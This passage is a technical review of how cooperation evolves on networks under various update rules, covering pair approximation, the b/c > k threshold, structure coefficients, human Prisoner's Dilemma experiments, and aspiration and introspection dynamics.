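Under the death-birth rule, the row of cooperators can grow when the boundary defector dies. The boundary cooperator, whose payoff is b − 2c, then competes for the empty site with the second defector, whose payoff is 0. The row can shrink when the boundary cooperator dies. The second cooperator, whose payoff is 2b − 2c, then competes with the boundary defector, whose payoff is b. The cooperator's payoff advantage is b − 2c in both cases, so in a large population selection favours cooperation if b/c > 2.

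Under the birth-death rule, the row grows if the boundary cooperator's offspring replaces the boundary defector, and shrinks if the reverse happens. The contest is now between these two individuals, and the defector always earns 2c more. Pairwise comparison pits the same two against each other, with the same outcome. Under imitation, both kinds of contest occur, and the threshold is b/c > 4.

### Pair approximation

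On most other networks, a group of cooperators breaks up into irregular patches, and the number of cooperators no longer determines what can happen next. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore tracked both the share x of cooperators in the population and the probability q that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. Their method, pair approximation, assumes that once an individual's strategy is known, the strategies of its neighbours are independent of one another.

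Let q′ be the probability that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from both ends gives x(1 − q) = (1 − x)q′, so x and q determine q′.

Suppose first that payoffs have no effect. When the offspring of a neighbouring cooperator replaces a defector, the new cooperator has its parent as one neighbour, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q′. The number of links between cooperators rises by 1 + (k − 1)q′ on average. When the offspring of a defector replaces a cooperator, one neighbour is the defecting parent, so the population loses (k − 1)q such links on average. Both replacements are equally common without selection. The number of links therefore settles when

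(k − 1)(q − q′) = 1.

Among k − 1 of its neighbours, a cooperator then has on average one more cooperator than a defector has among k − 1 of its own. Combining this with the equation for q′ gives

q = ((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1).

On a square lattice with 10 percent cooperators, 40 percent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate (q = 0.4), compared with about 7 percent of a defector's (q′ ≈ 0.07).

This clustering develops quickly, in a number of steps of order N. The share x changes much more slowly, because random drift takes on the order of N² steps to alter it substantially and selection changes it only in proportion to w. We can therefore treat q as always at its settled value, which leaves x as the only variable.

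### The rule b/c > k

Now let payoffs matter, and suppose that under the death-birth rule a cooperator and a defector compete for a place left by a dead neighbour. The dead individual had given both of them the same amount, so only their other k − 1 neighbours make a difference to the help they receive. The cooperator's advantage is

[b(k − 1)q − ck] − b(k − 1)q′ = b(k − 1)(q − q′) − ck = b − ck.

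Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k. The advantage is the same at every x, so cooperation then meets both standards of success, with ρ_C > 1/N > ρ_D. For large N, the fixation probability of a single cooperator is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/2)(b − ck).

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the result with Hamilton's rule from kin selection theory. William Hamilton had shown in 1964 that help between relatives can evolve if b/c > 1/r, where r is their relatedness. On a large regular network, 1/k takes the place of r.

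For imitation, we also have to count contests with the updating individual itself. A cooperator has an advantage of b − ck over a defector when both are neighbours of the updating individual. If the updating individual is one of the two, the advantage is only −ck, because the defector then receives help from the cooperator it is competing with. A defector about to copy a given cooperator has (k − 1)(1 − q′) other defecting neighbours on average, and a cooperator about to copy a given defector has (k − 1)q other cooperating neighbours. These two numbers add up to k. Taking both directions of change together, there are k contests between neighbours and two with the updating individual, so selection favours cooperation if

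k(b − ck) − 2ck > 0, or b/c > k + 2.

The death-birth calculation extends to any two-strategy game. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that a single newcomer using the first strategy is favoured over neutrality if

(k² + 2k + 1)R + (2k² − 2k − 1)S > (k² − k + 1)T + (2k² + k − 1)P.

For k = 4, the condition is 25R + 23S > 13T + 35P. As k grows, it approaches R + 2S > T + 2P, the one-third law.

Researchers still use the method for new models. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026) let the game between two neighbours change over time, as terms of trade do with the seasons. Their conditions depend only on the payoffs averaged over all the games, because weak-selection conditions are linear in payoffs.

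Pair approximation assumes a population much larger than k and is exact only on an infinite tree, a network without closed loops. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* also lists the assumption that the network has no triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of an individual are neighbours of each other. But in simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, the approximation worked well even on lattices, which have many loops. They ran a million invasions for each setting at w = 0.01, with 100 or 500 individuals and between 2 and 10 neighbours each. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary for selection to favour cooperation but not always sufficient. The discrepancy was larger in the smaller populations.

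They also simulated irregular networks, using the average number of neighbours as k, and found that the rule b/c > k fit slightly less well. Exact conditions for such networks came later, as did experiments that tested the rule with people.

The rule concerns the spread of cooperation from one cooperator to the whole population. Minus van Baalen and David Rand had earlier studied only whether a few cooperators could start to spread, in a model where some sites are empty. Ohtsuki and colleagues give van Baalen and Rand's condition as b/c > k²/(k − 1), or b/c > 5.33 on a square lattice.

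### The exact condition for finite populations

In *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), Taylor, Day and Wild derived an exact weak-selection condition for the donation game on symmetric networks, in which any two individuals could swap places without changing the pattern of links. Rings, complete networks and lattices with opposite edges joined have this property.

They used Hamilton's inclusive fitness method, which adds up the effects of an act on everyone's reproduction, weighting each effect by relatedness to the actor. This requires knowing how closely an individual is related to its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. When mutation is rare, relatedness falls in proportion to the number of births that separate two individuals, counted along both lines of descent from their common ancestor. We call the average of this number their separation.

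The separations follow from a walk that starts at one individual and moves to a random neighbour at each step. For any two different individuals, the most recent birth on their lines of descent placed one of them next to its parent, and going back to the parent removes one birth. Each step from a position other than the starting point therefore reduces the separation from the starting individual by 1 on average. A step from the starting point raises it from 0 to the separation of two neighbours. Over a long walk, the increases and decreases must balance. The walk spends 1/N of its time at the starting point, so the separation of neighbours is N − 1.

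A second step reduces this to N − 2. After two steps, the walk is back at its starting point with probability 1/k, in which case the third step adds N − 1 instead of subtracting 1. The averages are as follows, with values for a 10×10 lattice.

| Steps from the starting individual | Average separation | N = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | N − 1 | 99 |
| 2 | N − 2 | 98 |
| 3 | N − 3 + N/k | 122 |

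Under the death-birth rule, an individual competes for vacancies with the other neighbours of the vacant places, who are two steps away. When a helper pays c, individuals two steps from the helper benefit. When a neighbour gains b, individuals two steps from that neighbour lose, and they are three steps from the helper. An act's effect is favourable if those who gain are more closely related to the helper than those who lose. On the 10×10 lattice, selection therefore favours cooperation if

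b × (122 − 99) > c × (98 − 0), or b/c > 98/23 ≈ 4.26.

For general N and k, the condition is b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2). If k is less than N/2, this becomes

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

If k is N/2 or more, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so no benefit is large enough. On the complete network, selection never favours cooperation. The thresholds for 100 individuals rise steeply:

| Neighbours | b/c must exceed |
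|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4.26 |
| 10 | 12.25 |
| 20 | 32.7 |
| 40 | 196 |
| 50 or more | never enough |

With 500 individuals and ten neighbours each, the threshold is 10.4. This helps to explain why Ohtsuki and colleagues found a larger discrepancy in populations of 100. The exact formula depends only on N and k, so triangles make no difference to this game under this rule. According to *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, they do matter in public goods games on networks, where exact thresholds depend on how common triangles are, and pair approximation misses this dependence.

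Taylor and colleagues tested their condition in simulations with three neighbours per individual and populations of 6 to 20, and it predicted the results well even though the cost was a moderate 0.1. On the Petersen graph, in which ten individuals have three neighbours each, b/c must exceed 6, twice the threshold of 3 given by b/c > k.

Meeting the condition gives cooperators only a slight advantage when selection is weak. In Débarre, Hauert and Doebeli (2014), in *Social evolution in structured populations*, a more general formula for the fixation probability reduces in this case to

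ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (w/2N) × [b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)].

On the 10×10 lattice with b = 6, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a single cooperator has a 1.08 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a neutral newcomer.

### Why birth-death and pairwise comparison never favour cooperation

The same separations give the result for the birth-death rule. An individual's offspring now replaces one of its direct neighbours, so competition takes place one step away. If a helper's neighbour gains b, the losers are that neighbour's own neighbours. They are two steps from the helper, and one of them is the helper. On the 10×10 lattice their average separation from the helper is 98, while the neighbour's is 99. Those who lose are on average slightly more closely related to the helper than the one who gains. The total effect is

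b × (98 − 99) − c × (99 − 0) = −b − 99c,

or −b − c(N − 1) in general. This is never positive, and it does not depend on k. The 2004 condition for a well-mixed population gives exactly the same expression for the donation game.

Under pair approximation, when a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than the defector has. But the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour, so both receive the same amount of help on average. They differ only in the cost of cooperating, so the cooperator earns ck less.

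The argument also applies to pairwise comparison, where, as under the birth-death rule, whoever receives help competes directly with the helper. Without selection, both rules choose a random link and a random direction along it, although under pairwise comparison the individual copies only some of the time. Under weak selection, both rules favor one direction over the other in proportion to the payoff difference across the link. On a regular network, the Fermi process therefore has the same condition for cooperation as the birth-death rule, and so does every other smooth copying function with a positive slope at zero.

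*Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) showed that birth-death updating never favours cooperation, whatever the initial number and arrangement of cooperators and defectors, whereas death-birth updating can.

In a well-mixed population, everyone is everyone else's neighbour, so competition is not local. Setting k = N − 1 in the exact death-birth condition gives −b − c(N − 1) > 0, the same condition as under the other update rules. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, found that the order of birth and death then affects only how far the fixation probability deviates from 1/N. The deviation is slightly smaller under the death-birth rule because a fit individual may die before it reproduces. Agreement between update rules in a well-mixed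 population is therefore not evidence that they will agree on a network.

### Mixing the rules

Few natural populations strictly alternate one death with one birth, so it is troubling that the order should decide whether cooperation can evolve. Zukewich and colleagues studied a mixture in which each step follows the death-birth rule with probability δ and the birth-death rule otherwise. In a large population, the cooperator's advantage is the average of the two earlier results:

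δ(b − ck) + (1 − δ)(−ck) = δb − ck.

Selection therefore favours cooperation if b/c > k/δ. On a square lattice, the threshold is 4 for pure death-birth updating, 8 for an even mixture and 40 if one step in ten follows the death-birth rule. Pure birth-death updating is the only case in which no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough. Zukewich and colleagues conclude that results based on that rule alone may not hold if the model changes slightly. In practice, however, a threshold of 40 is too high for most kinds of help, so a population with mostly birth-death updating would behave much like one with only birth-death updating.

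They explain the difference with two effects that Hamilton had distinguished. Cooperators gain from living next to other cooperators, but this gain doesn't help cooperation spread if they only replace one another. Under the birth-death rule, the two effects cancel exactly. Zukewich and colleagues argue that cooperation succeeds under the death-birth rule because everyone is equally likely to die, so relatives don't compete. More precisely, according to Débarre and colleagues, competition still occurs, but between individuals two steps apart, who are less closely related on average.

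Débarre and colleagues also allowed payoffs to affect survival as well as reproduction. In both rules, the population first selects one individual from everybody and then a second from among the first one's neighbours. What matters is which of these choices depends on payoffs. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* reports the same division for the four possible combinations:

| Order | Payoffs affect | Choice that depends on payoffs | Can selection favour cooperation? |
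|---|---|---|---|
| Death, then birth | Reproduction | Second, among neighbours | Yes |
| Birth, then death | Survival | Second, among neighbours | Yes |
| Birth, then death | Reproduction | First, from everybody | No |
| Death, then birth | Survival | First, from everybody | No |

An act of help can do both, as when shared food keeps a neighbour alive and also lets it raise more young. Suppose that under the death-birth rule, help adds b₁ to a neighbour's survival and b₂ to its reproduction, while costing the helper c₁ in survival and c₂ in reproduction. On a large regular network, the condition of Débarre and colleagues reduces to

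b₂/(c₁ + c₂) > k.

Costs have the same effect in either form, but a benefit to survival does not affect the outcome. Predicting whether a particular kind of help can evolve would therefore require knowing how it benefits the recipient and over what distance the recipient then competes.

Their condition also covers networks in which an individual can replace itself, as under the imitation rule. For imitation on the 10×10 lattice, it gives a threshold of 6.56, compared with k + 2 = 6 in a very large population.

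Another variation uses one network for playing the game and another for competition. If each individual plays with h others and competes with g, and l of these links belong to both networks, then in a large population under the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds gh/l. With four neighbours on each network and two in common, the benefit has to be more than 8 times the cost. If the networks have no links in common, selection does not favour cooperation however large the benefit is.

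The update rule matters even when fitness does not depend on a game. Dew and Overton (2025), in *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*, study the star, a network with one central individual linked to all the others. The star amplifies the effect of fitness differences under the birth-death rule and suppresses it under the death-birth rule. Brewster, Huang and colleagues, in *The Mixed Birth-Death/death-Birth Moran Process*, analyse mixtures of the two rules for mutants with constant fitness. They prove that an even mixture gives a single neutral mutant a fixation probability of exactly 1/N on any connected network with two-way links.

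### The structure coefficient

By 2009, researchers had worked out weak-selection conditions for many combinations of network and update rule. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, proved that the comparison between two strategies always has the same form. The first strategy is favoured over the second if

σR + S > T + σP.

The structure coefficient σ depends on the population structure, update rule, population size and mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. Tarnita and colleagues call a strategy favoured if it makes up more than half of the population on average when mutations keep reintroducing both strategies. When mutations are rare, the favoured strategy is the one with the higher fixation probability.

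The proof has two steps. If the probabilities of change vary smoothly with payoffs near w = 0, the first strategy's average share is 1/2 plus a correction that is linear in the payoffs. The condition therefore has the form

m₁R + m₂S > m₃T + m₄P,

for some numbers m₁ to m₄ that do not depend on the game. Next, suppose that the update rule treats the strategies alike apart from their payoffs. Swapping their names exchanges R with P and S with T, so the second strategy does better if m₁P + m₂T > m₃S + m₄R. The first then does better if m₄R + m₃S > m₂T + m₁P. This must be the same condition as before for every game, which is possible only if m₁ = m₄ and m₂ = m₃. Dividing by m₂ gives the result, with σ = m₁/m₂. A further assumption, that a higher S does not harm the first strategy, ensures that the division does not reverse the inequality.

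In the donation game, the condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b. If σ is greater than 1, this means

b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1),

and if σ is 1 or less, it never holds. For rare mutations, the coefficients are

| Population and update rule | σ | Value for N = 100, k = 4 | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | (N − 2)/N | 0.98 | never enough |
| Symmetric network, birth-death or pairwise comparison | (N − 2)/N | 0.98 | never enough |
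| Symmetric network, death-birth | [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N] | 1.613 | 4.26 |

The last row recovers the threshold for the 10×10 lattice, since 2.613/0.613 is 4.26. In a very large population, the death-birth coefficient is (k + 1)/(k − 1), and the coefficient for the mixture that Zukewich and colleagues studied is (k + δ)/(k − δ).

Tarnita and colleagues also used this relationship in reverse, finding σ from the threshold for the donation game, which is often easier to analyse than a general game. The same σ applies to every two-strategy game on that structure. It measures how much more encounters between players with the same strategy count than encounters between players with different strategies. A σ above 1 can therefore help a strategy that gives a high payoff when everyone uses it, even if it is the riskier choice.

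Tit-for-tat against always-defect is an example. With the payoffs that Nowak and colleagues used in 2004, the condition is n > 2.5/σ, where n is the average number of rounds. Under the death-birth rule in a large population, the thresholds are

| Neighbours | Rounds needed to be favoured over defection | Rounds needed to be favoured over neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 2.09 |
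| 20 | 2.26 | 2.59 |
| Very many | 2.5 | 3 |

When the game lasts 2.2 rounds on average, weak selection favours always-defect by both standards in a large well-mixed population, but tit-for-tat by both standards if everyone has four or eight neighbours. σ determines only which of the two strategies does better, not whether either is favoured over neutrality or is evolutionarily stable, so the last column comes from the separate condition of Ohtsuki and colleagues.

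Zukewich and colleagues compared their mixed rule with a well-mixed population for all games in which mutual cooperation beats mutual defection and everyone prefers a cooperating partner. In a large population their condition is

k(R + S − T − P) + δ(R − S + T − P) > 0.

The first bracket is the well-mixed condition, and the second is always positive in these games because R > S and T > P. Under weak selection, the network can therefore help cooperation but never hinder it. Under strong selection, the network sometimes hinders cooperation, for example in the snowdrift game.

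On networks, unlike in a well-mixed population, σ can also depend on the mutation rate. For a ring of five individuals under the death-birth rule, Tarnita and colleagues calculated σ to be 1.4 for rare mutations, but found 1.27 in simulations with a mutation rate of 0.2. This decrease raises the benefit-to-cost threshold for cooperation in the donation game from 6 to about 8.4.

The theorem also covers models without a fixed network. In one such model, individuals interact only with those who share a visible trait, and the trait can mutate. The highest possible σ in this model is 1 + √3 for a large population, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.15.

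With more than two strategies, one coefficient is no longer enough. Wage, in *Evolutionary Games on Structured Populations under Weak Selection*, proved that three are enough for any number of strategies. They are the weights in a sum of three comparisons, and selection favours a strategy if the sum is positive:

- σ₁ multiplies what the strategy earns against itself, minus the average of what each strategy earns against itself.
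- σ₂ multiplies what the strategy earns on average against all strategies, minus what they earn on average against it.
- σ₃ multiplies what the strategy earns on average against all strategies, minus the average of all payoffs in the game.

The third comparison describes a population in which all strategies are equally common, so it matters when mutation is frequent. In a large well-mixed population under the Moran process, σ₁ and σ₂ are both 1, and σ₃ equals the population size times the mutation rate. With only two strategies, the three coefficients combine into one, σ = (2σ₁ + σ₃)/(2σ₂ + σ₃).

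## 2010–2026: experiments on how people update, and rules without copying

On a network, the update rule determines whether weak selection can favour cooperation. To study which rule describes real behaviour, researchers have paid volunteers to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for many rounds on a virtual network. In each round, a player chooses one action towards all neighbours, then sees what those neighbours did and, in most experiments, what they earned. Many experiments include a control condition in which players change places after every round, so nobody has fixed neighbours.

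These experiments can show whether people behave as the theory assumes, and whether cooperation lasts under the conditions that favour it in the theory. They cannot measure a fixation probability, because the volunteers start with a mixture of actions and keep switching.

### How people respond to payoffs

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, fitted the Fermi function to the choices of 400 students. They divided the students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4×4 lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. In fifteen groups, students kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds; in the other ten, they changed places every round. Each encounter paid R = 30, S = 0, T = 40 and P = 10 cents. This is a donation game with b = 30 and c = 10, with 10 cents added to every payoff.

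About 70 percent of players cooperated at the start in both conditions. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between fixed and changing neighbours.

To estimate the intensity of selection, the researchers compared each player's payoff with that of the best-paid neighbour who had chosen the other action. The probability of switching rose with the payoff difference, and the best-fitting intensity was β = 1.20 ± 0.25. With payoffs in euros, this gives a 59 percent chance of switching when the neighbour earned 30 cents more, and 77 percent when the neighbour earned 1 euro more. Using the average payoff of such neighbours instead of the highest gave nearly the same β.

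Selection here is too strong for the first-order weak-selection formulas, which require the product of N, β and the payoff difference to be well below 1. A cooperator in this game earns 40 cents less per round than a defector with the same neighbours, so the product is 16 × 1.2 × 0.4, or about 7.7. Traulsen and colleagues warned that weak-selection results may not always apply at the intensity they measured.

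The players also switched at random far more often than most models assume. Defectors whose neighbours all defected still switched to cooperation 25 percent of the time, and cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 percent of the time. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 45 decisions, compared with 1,400 for the first. The researchers call this random switching exploration, and it has the same role as mutation.

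Cooperators and defectors also responded differently to the same payoff difference. In separate fits, a cooperator who earned as much as the best-paid defecting neighbour had a 53 percent chance of switching, while a defector in the corresponding position had a 31 percent chance. The theorem behind the structure coefficient σ assumes the update rule treats the two strategies alike apart from their payoffs. If people are more reluctant to give up defection than cooperation, a cooperator's fixation probability is below 1/N even when payoffs have no effect.

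Some of the exploration may have come from inexperience. In the first round, 38 percent of choices differed from those of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood. This share fell by about 4 percent of its value each round, which implies about 15 percent in the last round. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a comment on the experiment, suggests instead that exploration was profitable. In its simulations of the same game, random switching raised average payoffs over the first 25 rounds. The comment recommends running such experiments for at least 60 rounds.

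### Responding to actions instead of payoffs

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, used a larger lattice and found no clear sign of copying. Their 169 volunteers played on a 13×13 lattice with eight neighbours each. They played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, then 60 control rounds in changing positions, then 58 rounds with new fixed neighbours. The payoffs were R = 7, T = 10 and S = P = 0 cents. Cooperation started above 50 percent in the first part and at 32 percent in the last, and in both it fell to about the control level, which stayed near 20 percent.

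More than 70 percent of choices matched the action of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood, but with only two actions, many matches occur by chance. When the researchers randomly rearranged the players' positions in the data, they found about as many matches as before, so the high match rate is not strong evidence of imitation.

The players' choices depended more clearly on what their neighbours had done. After cooperating, players were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to cooperate when more neighbours had cooperated, and sometimes less likely. Grujić and colleagues called this pattern moody conditional cooperation, and classified 125 of the 169 players as following it in the first part of the experiment.

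In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) repeated the test with 1,229 people and payoffs in the same proportions. They placed 625 people on a 25×25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on an irregular network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Over 51 rounds, cooperation fell from around 60 percent to around 30 percent on both networks, although simulations had suggested that irregular networks should help cooperation most. In a further 59 rounds with changing neighbours, cooperation was low from the start. Players saw their neighbours' payoffs, but these did not predict a player's next action.

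Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the earlier data from 400 students and found both slightly more imitation than chance would produce and moody conditional cooperation. Players responded in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. They then fitted three rules to the data (imitation, the Fermi rule and moody conditional cooperation) and simulated populations that followed each one. Fixed neighbours did not increase cooperation under any of the three rules, even in much larger populations.

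Responses to payoffs are hard to distinguish from responses to actions, because neighbours' actions largely determine the payoffs. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) therefore showed 80 participants their neighbours' actions and earnings, and another 64 only the actions. They played for 50 rounds in groups of 16, again on 4×4 lattices. Cooperation fell from 50 percent to about 30 percent in both conditions. In a regression on individual choices, seeing payoffs lowered the odds of cooperating by 28 percent. Players who saw that a neighbour had earned more tended to adopt that neighbour's action, and the effect grew with the difference in earnings. People thus seem to imitate success when they can see it, although this changed overall cooperation very little.

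Conditional cooperation also makes it less clear what these experiments should count. The theorems concern strategies that an individual keeps until it copies another or dies. A person who follows a conditional rule may change actions every round without changing strategy. Applying the theory to such players would mean comparing their rules, as is done for tit-for-tat and always-defect. Counts of cooperative actions do not show which rules are spreading.

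### Testing the rule b/c > k

In several experiments where fixed neighbours failed to help, the theory did not predict that they would. The condition σR + S > T + σP, with σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1) for death-birth updating in a large population, holds if the number of neighbours is below

(R + T − S − P)/(T + P − R − S).

In the donation game this ratio is b/c. It was 3 in the experiment with 400 students, who each had four neighbours, and 5.67 on the 13×13 lattice, where each player had eight. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, likewise found that the network had no significant effect on contributions when 24 people played on each of five kinds of network. Each player had five neighbours, and the effective ratio was 2.67.

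In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), Rand, Nowak and colleagues made this argument and designed two experiments to test the rule. Each player had a place on a virtual ring and interacted with the nearest one, two or three people on each side.

In the first experiment, 109 students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with b/c = 6 and k = 2. Cooperation showed no significant trend when neighbours were fixed but tended to decline when they changed. In the second half, the odds of cooperating were 57 percent lower with changing neighbours (p = 0.039).

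The second experiment had 1,163 online participants, who played 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with 2, 4 and 6 neighbours (k). After an initial drop, cooperation stabilised in the treatments with b/c > k and continued to fall in the others. In the final round, the odds of cooperating were about twice as high when b/c exceeded k (p = 0.002). A higher b/c could encourage cooperation on any network, so the researchers also controlled for the ratio. The odds were still 1.6 times as high (p = 0.047). In three control treatments with b/c > k but changing neighbours, cooperation declined.

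Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs with b/c = 5 and four neighbours, expecting the rule to produce between 45 and 60 percent cooperation. They concluded that their results did not support those of Rand and colleagues, although they also cite a confirmation by Li and colleagues. But b/c > k is the condition for a large population. With 16 players, the exact condition for symmetric networks, b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), requires a ratio above 7, so the theory predicts that cooperation should fail in their experiment too. The same correction applied to the other experiments gives the following comparison:

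| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | b/c or equivalent | Exact threshold | Cooperation with fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues, 2010 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Declined |
| Grujić and colleagues, 2010 | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | Declined |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | Declined |
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Stable |
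| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 4 and 6 | 2.2 | Stable |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | Stable |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 | Declined |

The online treatments with b/c ≤ k also fall below their exact thresholds. The only clear exception is the large lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, where cooperation declined even though b/c was well above the threshold. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment had only one group on each network, and that its high-school students may have explored more than older participants.

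Exploration matters because it breaks up groups of cooperators. Suppose that an updating individual chooses a strategy at random with probability u and otherwise follows the death-birth rule. For a very large population, Rand and colleagues used the condition

b/c > 2k(1 − u)/(k − √(k² − 4(k − 1)(1 − u)²)),

which reduces to b/c > k when u is zero. It is exact for a ring with k = 2 and an approximation for a ring with more neighbours. A random choice changes the strategy only half the time, so u is twice the rate of spontaneous switching.

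| Spontaneous switching | Threshold for k = 2 | Threshold for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 4 |
| 5.1% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 11.3% | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 10.1 |

The 5.1 percent rate is how often cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection when b/c > k. Rand and colleagues give slightly higher thresholds for this rate, 3.35 and 4.99, which correspond to u = 0.12 instead of the 0.102 they state. Their successful treatments exceed the thresholds at either value of u. But defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 17.4 percent of the time. With the average of the two rates, 11.3 percent, the treatment with b/c = 4 and k = 2 falls below its threshold. On the large lattice of Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, a switching rate of about 10 percent would be enough to reverse the prediction.

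Clustering in the online experiment also differed from clustering in the weak-selection model. In the model, copying alone makes cooperators' neighbours more cooperative than defectors' neighbours, and the difference does not depend on payoffs. In the experiment, a cooperator's neighbours were about 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate than a defector's when b/c > k, but no more likely otherwise. Exploration may explain this, because cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 14.1 percent of the time when b/c ≤ k, nearly three times as often as when b/c > k. Payoffs therefore seem to have affected how often people abandoned cooperation, as well as whom they copied.

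The experiment supports the threshold more strongly than the mechanism behind it. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c > k, the benefit from one cooperating neighbour exceeds the cost of cooperating with all k neighbours. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore show the same threshold without copying anyone.

People can also respond to defectors by leaving them, which fixed networks do not allow. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, found that cooperation remained high when players could change their links often but failed when links changed only rarely. Players tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators.

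*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways moody conditional cooperators might adjust their behaviour over time. In the paper's simulations, only reinforcement learning, in which players adjust to the results of their own past actions, reproduced all the experimental outcomes. This is a reason to consider update rules without copying.

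### Aspiration dynamics

In aspiration dynamics, players compare their payoff with a target and take no account of what others earn. At each step one random player, with payoff π and target L, switches to the other action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(L − π))).

A player who earns exactly L switches half the time. One who earns much less almost always switches, and one who earns much more rarely does. Since players can take up an action that nobody else is using, neither action takes over permanently. Cooperation is favoured if players cooperate more than half the time in the long run.

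Jinming Du, Bin Wu and colleagues analysed this rule for finite populations in 2014. The weak-selection condition for two-player games takes only a few lines to derive. At β = 0, a chosen player switches with probability one half regardless of payoffs, so in the long run everyone cooperates half the time, independently of everyone else. For small β, the switching probability is approximately 1/2 + β(L − π)/4. Let x be the long-run probability that a given player cooperates, and let π_C and π_D be that player's average payoffs from cooperating and defecting when all others act at random. In the long run, the player must switch from cooperation to defection as often as in the other direction. To first order, this means

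x/2 + (β/8)(L − π_C) = (1 − x)/2 + (β/8)(L − π_D).

The target L cancels, leaving x ≈ 1/2 + (β/8)(π_C − π_D). With average payoffs, π_C is (R + S)/2 and π_D is (T + P)/2, so

x ≈ 1/2 + (β/16)(R + S − T − P).

Under aspiration dynamics, weak selection favours cooperation if R + S > T + P, whatever the population size N. Copying rules in a well-mixed population approach this condition only as N becomes large.

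The network does not affect the condition either. The derivation relies only on a player's neighbours acting independently at β = 0, which is true on any network. Du, Wu and Long Wang reported this result in a 2015 paper, *Aspiration dynamics in structured population acts as if in a well-mixed one*. The structure coefficient σ is therefore 1 on every network. If payoffs are summed over neighbours, players with more neighbours respond more strongly, but in the same direction. The condition also stays the same if players have different targets, because each player's target cancels from that player's equation.

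This independence is a first-order result. With stronger selection, neighbours' actions become correlated, and both the network and the target can matter. In a donation game between two players with b = 3 and c = 1, solving the process exactly gives these long-run levels of cooperation:

| β | Target of 1 | Target of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 7% |

The first-order formula gives 48.75 percent at β = 0.1. At β = 5, players with the lower target are usually content with the zero payoff from mutual defection, so they stay there much longer.

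In the donation game, R + S − T − P is −2c, so weak selection never favours cooperation under this rule, whatever the benefit or the network. The condition b/c > k depends on copying, which places cooperators next to one another.

The same argument extends to groups of m players. As before, let A(k) and B(k) be the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector whose co-players include k cooperators. Cooperation is favoured if

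Σ [(m − 1)!/(k!(m − 1 − k)!)] × [A(k) − B(k)] > 0, with k running from 0 to m − 1.

The weights count the ways to choose the k cooperators, so evenly divided groups get the most weight. In the earlier five-person project, Moran and Fermi updating favour cooperation over defection in a large population if the project's value V exceeds 5, however many contributors it needs. Under aspiration dynamics, V must exceed 16 if the project needs one or all five contributors, 4 if it needs two or four, and 2.67 if it needs three.

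### Introspection dynamics

In introspection dynamics, a randomly chosen player compares their payoff with what the other action would have earned, given what everyone else is doing. The player then switches with the Fermi probability for the difference between the two payoffs. With two actions, this is the same as Blume's logit rule.

In the donation game, switching to cooperation lowers a player's payoff by c per encounter and does not affect the help the player receives. If payoffs are averaged, each player therefore cooperates in the long run with probability 1/(1 + exp(βc)). This formula is exact for any network and any β. The probability is always below one half and does not depend on the benefit b.

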